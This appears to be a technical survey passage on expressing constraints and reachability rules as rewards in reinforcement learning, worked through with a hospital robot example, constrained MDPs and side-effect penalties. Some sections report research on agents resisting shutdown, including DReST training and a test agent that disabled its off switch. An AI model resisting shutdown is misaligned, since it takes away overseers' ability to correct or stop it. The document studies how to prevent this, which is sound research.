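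Some designers may still refuse to randomise. Szepesvári points out that randomisation is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want to explain and reproduce decisions. But with several constraints, it is NP-hard even to determine whether any deterministic policy satisfies them all. The proof uses a map of N places and a reward of 1 for each departure from the starting place. Requiring the discounted total to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) forces a deterministic policy to return to the start every N steps, so it must visit every place exactly once per tour. Finding such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

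### Why the right multiplier still fails

A common idea is to calculate the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is the ideal rate for trading reward against the constraint, and use it as a fixed penalty. For the hospital robot, this multiplier is 6, because each additional entry gains 6 points.

Szepesvári calls this idea the "scalarization fallacy". With a multiplier of 6, the 5 per cent policy is optimal, but so is the policy that always enters the ward. Calculating the multiplier more precisely doesn't help, because a standard algorithm for ordinary decision problems will typically return a deterministic policy. Here, such a policy either never enters the ward and leaves the allowance unused, or always enters and breaks the rule.

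He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move with probability one third, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so always playing rock looks as good as randomising. But Bob could then switch to paper. Only Alice's random strategy remains good when Bob can respond. Similarly, a robot that always enters the ward is optimal only while the multiplier stays at 6, which is why constrained algorithms adjust the multiplier during training.

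### Which axioms the two rules break

The conditions in Bowling and colleagues' theorem show exactly which requirements of a cap or a strict priority a reward can't express. Suppose the designer ranks the policies that stay within the cap by return, and ranks every policy that exceeds it below all of them.

A policy that enters the ward on 10 per cent of runs and returns 10.6 breaks the cap, so the designer prefers the long route, which returns 10. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin before each run, following the 10 per cent policy on heads and taking the long route on tails, it enters on 5 per cent of runs and returns 10.3. The designer prefers this mixture to the long route. Independence rules out this pair of preferences, because mixing both options equally with the long route must not reverse the preference between them.

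*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* gives an intuitive argument for independence. Suppose the coin has been tossed but we haven't seen the result. If it landed tails, both options give us the long route. If it landed heads, one option gives us the 10 per cent policy and the other gives us the long route, which we prefer. So it seems we should choose the long route before seeing the coin.

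A hospital manager could reply that the danger to patients depends on the total number of entries, so what the robot may do on heads depends on what it does on tails. This is a sensible reason to have a cap, but once the coin lands on heads, a manager who judges only what follows would want to cancel the 10 per cent policy. A cap therefore works only if the hospital judges the robot's policy as a whole.

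The cap also violates continuity. The 5 per cent policy is better than the long route, which is better than always entering the ward. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of the 5 per cent policy and the policy that always enters to be exactly as good as the long route. No such mixture exists, because adding even a little of the policy that always enters exceeds the cap and makes the result worse than the long route.

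Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both failures in a small environment with four possible histories. Their continuity example mistakenly treats one history as breaking the constraint, although their table shows that it doesn't. Replacing that history with another from the table fixes the argument.

A strict priority compares policies first by their probability of entering the ward and then by return. It violates only continuity. No gain in return makes up for even a tiny chance of entry, so there is again no break-even mixture, as with the designer who treats rule (a) as absolute. Independence still holds, because mixing two policies with the same third policy shrinks their differences in entry probability and return but never reverses them.

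### Two numbers instead of one

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study what replaces a single reward when continuity fails. They start from a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, the utility of an outcome can be a list of numbers ordered lexicographically, which means each number matters only when two outcomes tie on all the earlier ones.

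Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom called Safety First, under which any positive chance of one particular outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. If preferences among safe gambles still satisfy continuity, two numbers are enough. A safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). We calculate a gamble's utility by averaging each number separately.

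If entering the ward is the unsafe outcome and ends the run, the hospital robot's options have these utilities:

| Option | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0 | 10 |
| Not setting out | 0 | 0 |
| Slippery corridor | −0.001 | 15.984 |
| Ward route | −1 | 0 |

The options are listed in the designer's order of preference. The corridor has the highest second number but still ranks below not setting out. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the method to individual steps and weight each step's reward by the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so points collected once disaster is certain are worth nothing.

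This ordering still ranks policies when none is perfectly safe, whereas a hard constraint would rule them all out. But it makes the robot switch itself off if that is the only way to avoid all risk of entry, as a very large penalty would.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, in a finite environment with discounting, a lexicographic problem always has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. They say CMDPs differ because only CMDPs violate independence. If preferences satisfy independence, a mixture of two policies is never better than both. Under a cap it can be, as in the coin toss example, and an ordinary reward can't reproduce that preference.

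A strict priority is easier to turn into a penalty, at least for choosing an optimal policy. In a known finite environment, a penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policies as the strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Their appendix gives an example with a continuous range of paths, in which the penalty method chooses a shorter path that goes partly through an unsafe region. The robot that cuts the corner near the ward has the same problem.

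### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate prove a general result about the ranking sense. Suppose a designer has several rewards, such as one for delivering medicine and one for staying out of the ward. The designer also has some rule that turns a policy's expected returns on these rewards into a ranking of all policies. The theorem states that if any Markov reward produces this ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

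R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a).

The new reward must work with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor, so a designer who proves that no weights work doesn't need to look for a cleverer reward.

Skalse and Abate compare this to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about group decisions. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The separate rewards correspond to the members. Harsanyi's proof doesn't apply directly, because it assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every distribution over them, while an environment can have infinitely many paths and its policies produce only some distributions over them.

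Several corollaries cover common ways of combining rewards:

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single reward may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, then by the next one to break ties | No two of the rewards differ in a meaningful way |
| Counting thresholds | By how many rewards reach their thresholds | For each threshold, either every policy reaches it or none does |
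| Constrained | By the second reward if the first reaches its threshold, and otherwise by the first | Both rewards rank policies identically, or the threshold doesn't lie strictly between the worst and best possible values |

In the first row, two rewards don't differ meaningfully if they rank policies in the same order or in reverse order, or if one of them ranks all policies equally.

We can check the result for the constrained objective on the hospital robot. The designer ranks policies higher as their probability of entry rises from 0 to 5 per cent. Just above 5 per cent, a policy ranks below every admissible one, and policies rank lower still as the probability increases further. A weighted sum changes linearly over the same range, so it can't rise and then fall.

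A weighted sum also fails to rank policies by how many targets they meet. Suppose the hospital wants an average return of at least 12 and entry on at most 5 per cent of runs. A robot that never enters meets only the entry target, and one that enters on half of its runs meets only the return target. A robot that enters on 20 per cent of runs returns 11.2 and meets neither. It should rank below the other two, but any weighted sum puts it between them or makes all three equal.

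A strict priority requires a positive weight on delivery, because otherwise the long route would tie with not setting out. But with a positive weight, the long route has a higher weighted score than not setting out when the chance of entry is small enough, which violates the priority.

The last exception in the table is a cap of zero entries, which puts the threshold exactly at the best possible value, so the corollary doesn't cover it. A robot that never enters the ward meets this cap, although Skalse and Abate remark that no policy meets the constraint in this case. The argument about strict priorities applies here too, so a single reward can't produce the ranking.

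### Do only optimal policies matter?

The theorem uses the ranking sense. One objection to this is that the order of policies nobody would deploy doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the optimal policy, but this reply is stronger for one of the two rules than for the other.

The objection is fairly strong for a strict priority. With a penalty of 12,000 per entry, the reward can still rank a policy that sometimes enters the ward above a safe one, but only if its extra return before penalties outweighs the expected penalty. No policy returns more than 16 before penalties, so a policy can beat a safe one that returns at least 0 only if it averages fewer than one entry per 750 runs. Larger penalties reduce this error further but are harder to learn from.

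Many hospitals might accept the reward's ranking in these cases. A robot that delivers medicine reliably and enters the ward once in a million runs seems better than one that never leaves the pharmacy. A hospital that accepts this ranking doesn't hold a strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that cases where objectives can't be traded off may be less common in practice.

The objection doesn't help with rule (c), because the polytope argument is already about optimal policies. It shows that even perfect training wouldn't reliably produce the 5 per cent policy. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that the reward also misranks the alternatives, but the designer's problem doesn't depend on that.

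### Randomness from a reward that spans several runs

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training AI agents to have no preference about how long they run, because advanced agents might resist being shut down. It defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one chooses between them at random. The training therefore needs a reward that makes random choice optimal. A reward for single runs can't make it the only optimal behaviour, for the same reason that it can't single out the 5 per cent policy.

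Their solution is a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. It groups runs into a series, and the reward in each run depends on the agent's choices in earlier ones. The agents move around small grids collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the run longer. In run i of a series, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of times the agent chose the same length earlier in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest discounted coin total available at the chosen length. The constant λ, which is unrelated to the multiplier λ in constrained optimisation, lies between 0 and 1. If the agent had divided its earlier runs evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times. The reward is therefore lower for lengths it has chosen more often than this and higher for lengths it has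 chosen less often.

Suppose a series has two runs, the agent chooses one of two lengths for each run, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects every available coin. The agent earns 1 on the first run. On the second, it earns 0.949 if it repeats its first choice and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the same length has an expected total of 1.949, while one that tosses a fair coin each time has an expected total of 2.001. Because the same policy makes both choices, the expected total depends on the square of the probability of choosing the long run. Plotted against that probability, it is a curve that peaks in the middle, whereas a reward for single runs gives a straight line.

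The method works only if the agent can't tell the runs apart. An agent that knew which run it was in could choose the short run first and the long run second, for a total of 2.054 without randomizing. Thornley and colleagues hide this information and prove that every optimal policy then chooses each length with equal probability and collects as many coins as possible for the chosen length. The proof requires only that a series contain more than one run.

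On an example grid, 10 agents trained with the DReST reward chose between two lengths with an average entropy of 0.99, equivalent to a split of about 54 to 46. Entropy measures randomness here, and is 1 for a fair choice between the two lengths and 0 for a fixed one. Another 10 agents trained with an ordinary coin reward averaged 0.20, equivalent to about 97 to 3. The DReST agents collected 90 per cent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary agents, and learned to do so about as quickly.

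A simpler way to get randomness is to choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values. If the odds between two options are e raised to the difference in their values, a ward penalty of about 8.94 gives the hospital robot a 5 per cent entry rate. But Thornley and colleagues point out that such a rule randomises every choice, including those where one action should never occur. At a junction where a pointless detour would lose the robot 2 points, it would take the detour about 12 per cent of the time.

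The agents in these experiments were very simple and stored a separate policy entry for each situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since used DReST to train agents based on neural networks, which also came close to the best possible scores on both measures, again in small grids. The paper presents this as a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. It is a separate question whether agents that choose randomly in training will also not resist shutdown in deployment, and Thornley and colleagues call their own argument that they won't "somewhat speculative".

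DReST aims for an even split, but the hospital could use the same idea to get 5 per cent. Suppose it groups runs into batches of 20 and the robot can't tell the runs apart. At each entry, the reward subtracts 6.32 points for every earlier entry in the batch. If the robot enters with probability p, a batch contains 190p² pairs of entries on average, so its expected return is

200 + 120p − 6.32 × 190p².

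This is highest when p is just under 0.05. The reward expresses rule (c) almost exactly, but the designer had to know that the short route gains 6 points. If building work raises the gain to 8, the best probability rises to 6.7 per cent, so the robot breaks the cap. Thornley and colleagues saw a similar effect when they stopped adjusting for the coins available at each length. With λ at 0.9 and one length worth ten times as much as the other, entropy still exceeded 0.5, but an entropy of 0.5 allows a split as uneven as 89 to 11.

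If the hospital would accept a quota of one entry per batch, it doesn't need randomness. It can treat the 20 runs as one long run and add a bit to the state that records whether the robot has used its entry. Any sufficiently large penalty for a second entry enforces the quota, even if the gain from the short route changes. The average return is still 10.3 per run. But the robot may now enter on the first run of every batch, so a quota does not meet the requirement if the hospital wants each run to have at most a 5 per cent chance of entry.

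## What if the rule concerns what the agent could still do?

Whether the robot obeys rule (d), that it is never anywhere from which it cannot reach the charger, depends on the building.

Suppose the ward is closed, so the robot can't use the short route, and the long route still takes 10 steps for a return of 10. Six steps along the long route, beside the charger, a door leads into a dead-end passage with a hatch at the far end. The robot can hand the medicine through the hatch after a total of 8 steps, for a return of 12. The passage door opens both ways in one building, but locks behind the robot in another building with the same layout.

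The best admissible route is through the passage in the building with the two-way door, and the long route in the building with the locking door. But each route involves the same locations and actions in both buildings, so any Markov reward gives it the same total in both.

| Penalty for going through the door | Passage | Long route | With the two-way door | With the locking door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
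| 0 | 12 | 10 | best route | breaks rule (d) |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | tie | tie |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | needlessly long route | best route |

No other table of rewards does better, because the passage would need a higher total reward than the long route in one building and a lower one in the other. Adding memory doesn't help either, since the robot's history up to the hatch is also the same in both buildings.

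### Rewards that depend on the transition function

Skalse and Abate take the word "modal" from philosophy, where a modal fact concerns what is possible or necessary, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower could have been a colour other than brown. They define a modal reward function R◇(s, a, τ), which depends on the state s, the action a and the transition function τ. In one of their examples, the reward is +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot return to its starting state.

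Their Theorem 3 shows that for any modal reward and any one transition function τ, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way. But a single ordinary reward does this for every τ only if the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that its dependence on τ makes no real difference to the rankings.

The first half of the theorem holds because a designer who knows τ can tabulate R◇(s, a, τ) for every state and action, and that table is an ordinary reward. The second half follows directly from the definition of "vacuous". The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an ordinary reward can express a particular rule, and we need an example like the two doors to show that a rule can't be expressed this way. The example also works in the strong sense, so the failure doesn't depend on how the reward ranks policies that nobody would deploy.

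Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic can't express rules about what the agent could still do, because its formulas describe only what happens along a path. Computation tree logic, a related language that describes branching futures, can express many of these rules.

### One task in several environments

The acceptable policies differ between the two buildings. Abel and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.7 that a single reward can fail even when the same policies are acceptable everywhere.

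In the proof, the agent starts in one of two states, left or right, with equal probability. The task is to take action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent that does the task ends up staying on the left. The second environment swaps the effects of the actions, so the same policy ends up staying on the right. If the reward depends only on the state, it must be higher on the left in the first environment and higher on the right in the second. Rewards of +1 and −1 can meet either requirement alone, but no single state-based reward can meet both.

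The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist when the reward can also depend on the action. Their own example isn't one of them, because a reward of 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one works in both environments. A reward of this kind can make any one stationary deterministic policy optimal in any environment. It doesn't help with rule (d), because the correct action at the passage door changes with the lock.

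A designer with a short list of possible environments can at least check whether one reward works in all of them. Abel and colleagues combine the linear inequalities for all the environments into a single linear program. The program finds a suitable reward if one exists, but none exists for the two doors.

### What if the designer knows the building?

One objection is that a designer with a floor plan can list the places from which the robot can't reach the charger and penalise entering them. Theorem 3 shows that this works. Skalse and Abate reply that making the list is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments the designer doesn't know.

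For a single hospital with 20 locations, the objection seems right to me​‌—

the list is short, and a program can compute it from the plan in a moment. The reply is stronger for a fleet of robots in buildings that no one has mapped, or for a building that changes. If someone replaces a lock after training, the designer's table is out of date, and nothing in the reward reveals this.

Skalse and Abate also argue that modal instructions can make behaviour more robust when an agent trained in an imperfect simulator works in the real world. They suggest telling the agent to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly reach one. This adds a safety margin, but a modal reward computed in a simulator depends on the simulator's transition function. If the door opens both ways in the simulator but locks in the real world, the trained robot will still go in.

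If the robot can sense the type of lock, the designer can keep an ordinary reward by adding the lock type to the state and penalising entry only when the door locks. The designer must then anticipate every feature that could trap the robot.

The designer can also require the robot to use the ability that the rule protects. Suppose the run ends only when the robot reaches the charger after delivering, with one bit of memory to record the delivery. With the two-way door, the passage route and the trip back take 10 steps, for a return of 10, and the long route takes 14, for a return of 6. With the locking door, a robot in the passage loses a point per step forever, so it takes the long route. The same reward now gives an admissible route in both buildings, but each run takes 2 to 4 extra steps. The change also replaces rule (d) with a stricter rule, which doesn't suit every ability. For example,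 a hospital that wants the robot to be able to make an emergency stop won't want it to make one on every run.

### Relative reachability

A designer can write a formula that computes the penalty from the environment instead of listing bad states. Researchers developed such formulas mainly to stop agents from causing side effects that no one had thought to forbid. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), these methods typically define a baseline, often what would happen if the agent did nothing, and penalise deviations from it.

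Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states an action puts out of reach. Let reach(x, y) be the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state x to state y. If x is the state after the action, b is the baseline state and n is the number of states, the penalty is

d(x, b) = (1/n) Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(x, y), 0),

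where the sum runs over all states y. The agent receives its task reward minus β·d, where β is a fixed weight.

In the hospital, the baseline is the robot waiting outside the passage door, where it can reach all 20 locations. If the door opens both ways, the robot can still reach all 20 from inside, so d = 0. If the door locks, it can reach only the passage and the hatch, losing 18 of 20, so d = 0.9. With β = 5, the passage route returns 12 in the two-way building and 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 in the locking one. The long route returns 10 in both, so the same formula and weight give the right route in each building. Any β above 2.22 would also give the right routes.

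This calculation treats the hatch and the bed as ordinary locations, although the run ends there. If the designer counts nothing as reachable after the run ends, delivering at the bed loses all 20 locations, and delivering at the hatch loses the remaining 2. Both routes then lose 20 in total and incur the same penalty of 5, so the robot goes through the locking door. This is the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping, because when only the robot's own movements change the state, the penalty for each step is the drop in a potential, the share of locations still within reach.

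The formula also gives every location equal weight, but rule (d) concerns only the charger. If the charger stood alone in a bay with a one-way door, leaving the bay would break the rule but make only 1 of the 20 locations unreachable, for a penalty of 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance. Putting all the weight on the charger turns the formula into a penalty for breaking rule (d).

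### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives, and Krakovna and colleagues illustrate two with conveyor belts. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt may then put it back on the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty.

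The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. In three small grid environments, relative reachability with this baseline led to the desired behaviour. But for each environment, the researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. The tests show that a suitable weight existed, but they don't show that a designer could find it without such a measure.

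Stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the passage door locks one step after the robot enters. When it enters, the robot can still turn back, so there is no loss to penalise. On the next step the door locks whether the robot moves or waits, so there is again no difference to penalise, and the robot ends up trapped without any penalty. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating the agent doing nothing from then on, once after the action and once after the baseline, and comparing the two futures.

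Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for comparison. In their example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

The method needs a simulator for the baseline, and it needs the reachability between every pair of states. For 20 locations, that is 400 pairs. If the state also recorded whether each of 20 doors was open or shut, there would be about 21 million states and 440 trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact method is not tractable beyond small grids and suggest using a sample of representative states.

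### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, and for each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get on that reward after taking action a in state s. If ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

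R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here λ is a fixed weight, not a multiplier that changes during training. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for reaching the charger. Going through the two-way door changes its value slightly, but going through the locking door reduces it to zero.

The auxiliary rewards need not involve the charger. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects, presumably because being trapped or breaking things makes most goals harder. With 30 random rewards and a model for simulating delayed effects, their agent behaved as intended in all five small test environments. The original version of relative reachability failed in two of them. They attribute this to its baseline and to its penalising only losses.

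The model-free agent failed a test in which it should have let itself be switched off. Disabling the switch should have incurred a penalty of 250 before scaling, but the penalty was only 1 because it compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for a single step, after which the agent could still disable it.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so that an agent has no incentive to gain options by avoiding shutdown. This works poorly for rule (d), because a robot that wedges the passage door open is penalised for making the charger easier to reach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) averages only the losses. That suits rule (d) better, but a version of Turner and colleagues' agent that counted only losses disabled the switch in the shutdown test.

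Skalse and Abate sketch a similar scheme for modal tasks in general but have not tested it. For the rule about returning to the start, they multiply the task reward by a number that falls to zero when the agent can no longer return. The scheme would need care with the hospital robot, which gets a reward of −1 for each ordinary step. Once trapped, the robot would stop losing points for moving, so if it couldn't complete a delivery, it would do best to lock itself in.

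### What the agent has to find out

These methods spare the designer from listing the bad states, but someone or something still has to discover them. If the two doors look the same from outside, a robot that learns only from experience has to go through one to find out whether it locks, and going through the locking door already breaks the rule. Turner and colleagues' agents explored at random for 4,000 of their 6,000 training runs, which is harmless in a simulated grid. Their paper is explicitly about the final policy's behaviour, not mistakes during training.

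Agents can also learn about reversibility from recorded experience. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), Grinsztajn and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent can learn which actions are reversible from the order of observations, and use this to avoid irreversible ones. If the records show robots entering the passage but never leaving it, the door probably locks, though the records would look the same if every run ended at the hatch and no robot had tried to leave.

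The penalty's weight, λ, also remains a problem. Overman and Bayati (2026) argue in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and no guarantee about how often violations occur. Their method adjusts λ after each observed outcome to keep the long-run failure rate below a target. This suits a rule that tolerates some failures, but under rule (d) the first failure may leave the robot locked in the passage.

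## How does constrained optimisation work, and what does it guarantee?

Several of the penalties so far depended on a number the designer may not know, such as the 6 points that the short route gains or the chance of slipping into the ward. With constrained optimisation, the designer instead sets a budget, such as 0.05 ward entries per run, and an algorithm finds the penalty weight that keeps the robot within it. This can produce the 5 per cent behaviour that maximises return under rule (c), which no fixed penalty reliably produces. But the standard guarantee covers only an average over many runs, and most of these algorithms let the robot break the rule during training.

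### Rule (c) as a linear program

With a single cost c and a budget d, solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) means finding the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Both expectations are weighted sums of the visit frequencies x(s, a), so a designer who knows the transition probabilities can write the problem as a linear program, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains. The program maximises Σ r(s, a)x(s, a) over the polytope of possible frequencies while keeping the total cost Σ c(s, a)x(s, a) at or below d.

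Dividing each action's frequency in a state by the sum over all actions in that state then gives the policy: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′).

For the hospital robot, let x₁ be the expected number of times per run that it takes the short route, and x₂ the same for the long route. If we leave out pointless detours, the program is to maximise 16x₁ + 10x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁ ≤ 0.05 and neither variable being negative. The solution is x₁ = 0.05 and x₂ = 0.95, for a return of 10.3. Raising the budget to 0.06 would raise the return to 10.36, a gain of 6 per unit of budget, which equals the optimal multiplier.

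A budget of zero amounts to a hard constraint, because costs are never negative. Szepesvári suggests encoding forbidden states this way, but he sets the discount factor for that cost to zero, which would count only the first step of each run. Any positive discount factor would count the later steps too.

Standard software usually solves these programs quickly. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, and Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that the problem is still NP-hard when stationary random policies are allowed, if the constraints use many different discount factors. For a learning agent, though, the bigger obstacle is that the program needs the transition probabilities and a separate variable for every state-action pair.

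### The multiplier and the primal-dual loop

Learning algorithms usually work with the Lagrangian, a function that combines the return and the constraint:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π and C(π) is its expected cost. Suppose an opponent chooses λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds its budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy stays within its budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). The best policy against this opponent therefore has the highest return of any policy within the budget.

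For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. A primal-dual algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy under the reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's average cost C(π).
3. Replace λ with λ + η(C(π) − d), or with 0 if that is negative.

λ rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.

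The table applies this to rule (c) with η = 1 and λ starting at 0. In each iteration the robot learns the best route for the current λ and takes the long route if the two tie.

| Iteration | λ | Short route, 16 − λ | Long route | Entries per run | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 1 | +0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 15.05 | 10 | 1 | +0.95 |
| 7 | 5.70 | 10.30 | 10 | 1 | +0.95 |
| 8 | 6.65 | 9.35 | 10 | 0 | −0.05 |
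| 21 | 6.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 22 | 5.95 | 10.05 | 10 | 1 | +0.95 |
| 23 | 6.90 | 9.10 | 10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 42 | 5.95 | 10.05 | 10 | 1 | +0.95 |

From iteration 22 the pattern repeats every 20 iterations. The robot enters the ward in one of them and stays out in the other 19, so it averages 0.05 entries and 10.3 points per run, which matches the linear program's solution. But no single iteration produces a policy that enters the ward 5 per cent of the time. If the designer stops training at iteration 41, the robot never enters the ward, and if training stops at iteration 42, it always does.

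The multiplier also reflects how far past iterations have exceeded the budget. Each update adds η(C(π) − d) to λ, so if λ starts at 0, the total excess so far is at most λ/η. The robot has entered the ward in 11 of the first 100 iterations, 6 more than the budget allows, and λ is 6. If λ stays bounded, the average excess per iteration shrinks to zero as training continues.

### Which variable should change slowly?

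In the table, λ changes gradually, while the robot switches routes completely whenever λ crosses 6. Szepesvári argues that the policy should instead change slowly while λ adapts quickly.

His argument starts from the value the algorithm should improve, which is the value of L when the opponent has chosen the best λ against the current policy. According to Danskin's theorem, under certain conditions the slope of this value is the same as the slope of L with λ held at that best choice. A small step that improves the policy under the current λ therefore also improves this value, provided that the current λ is already the opponent's best choice against the policy.

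Suppose the hospital robot's probability of taking the short route can change only a little at a time. If the probability is above 0.05, λ soon rises past 6, which makes the probability fall. If it is below 0.05, λ soon falls below 6, which makes the probability rise. The probability therefore settles near 0.05.

Szepesvári simulated a similar problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent had to take the first action as rarely as possible, but at least half the time. When the policy's steps shrank faster than λ's, the probability of taking the first action converged to one half. When he swapped the step sizes, λ converged, but the policy kept swinging between always and never taking that action.

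He found the second arrangement in nearly all the papers on CMDPs that update the two variables at different speeds. He suggests this is partly because it lets researchers reuse existing algorithms for ordinary rewards unchanged. His own proposal isn't fully proven. The Lagrangian doesn't meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem, and he had seen no complete analysis. Even his successful simulation oscillated and converged slowly. Standard remedies for this are to average the successive policies or add a further penalty for violations to the Lagrangian.

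### Two algorithms for neural networks

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), whose adjusted weight beat most fixed penalties in the torque experiments, is one of the algorithms that change λ slowly. It updates its critic fastest, its policy more slowly, and λ slowest. The critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state.

A critic estimates discounted sums because it can build each state's estimate from the next state's. Constraints such as a cap on average torque or on the probability of a crash don't generally break down this way. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the policy and the critic on a substitute, the discounted sum of r − λc, but update λ by measuring the true constraint on complete runs. Even if the substitute is imperfect, λ still responds to the quantity the designer cares about.

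"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" proves that its algorithm, RCPO, converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. Besides technical assumptions, the proof requires that any policy whose substitute cost can't be reduced by small changes also satisfies the true constraint. In the torque example, applying no torque minimises the substitute cost and satisfies the true constraint. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final policy earns the highest return possible under the constraint.

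Szepesvári's simulation makes even convergence doubtful for a rule like (c). Proofs of this kind usually require the fast variable to settle at a point that moves smoothly as the slow one changes, but the hospital robot's best route jumps when λ crosses 6. The difficulty may be smaller for a torque cap, since a robot can apply slightly less torque without switching to a very different policy.

Tessler and colleagues also tested a cap on the probability that a simulated rover would crash. The rover had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and shorter paths passed more rocks. It sometimes moved in a random direction, and hitting a rock ended the run. With the cap at either 1 or 50 per cent, RCPO learned faster and more stably than a method that estimated the whole Lagrangian from complete runs.

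RCPO breaks the rule during training while λ is too low. Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al., 2017) aims to stay within the budget throughout training. It limits how far the policy can move in one update, and chooses the move within that limit that has the best predicted return while keeping predicted cost within the budget.

Suppose the hospital robot starts with the long route and can raise its probability of taking the short route by at most 0.02 per update. The probability rises from 0 to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.05, where it stays. It never oscillates or exceeds the cap.

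In larger problems the predictions come from samples and are accurate only near the current policy, so an update can still exceed the budget. The method also needs a starting policy that obeys the rule, or some way to reach one. According to Tessler and colleagues, it handles limits on discounted costs but not limits on averages, such as the torque cap. It had mixed results in the aircraft tests by Zeitler and colleagues.

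### Keeping the multiplier after training

If the policy oscillates with λ, one option is to keep updating λ after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes λ part of the state. During training, the agent meets many combinations of state and λ and learns a good action for each. After deployment, it continues to update λ from the costs it incurs and switches behaviour as λ changes.

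Their example is an agent that moves among three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it can go to either of the others, and from R₁ or R₂ it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at R₁ and a third at R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at R₀. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss achieves this by splitting the time equally among the three places. A deterministic policy always goes from R₀ to the same place, so it can't keep visiting both R₁ and R₂. With λ in the state, the agent doesn't need to randomise. R₁ and R₂ each have a multiplier that rises while the agent visits that place too little, until going there becomes worthwhile.

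Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the long-run averages along a single path meet every constraint. The expected average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest difference between a single step's cost and the budget. If we treat each hospital run as one step, B is 0.95, and with η = 1 the shortfall is at most about 0.45 points. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the measured averages are unbiased, and that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

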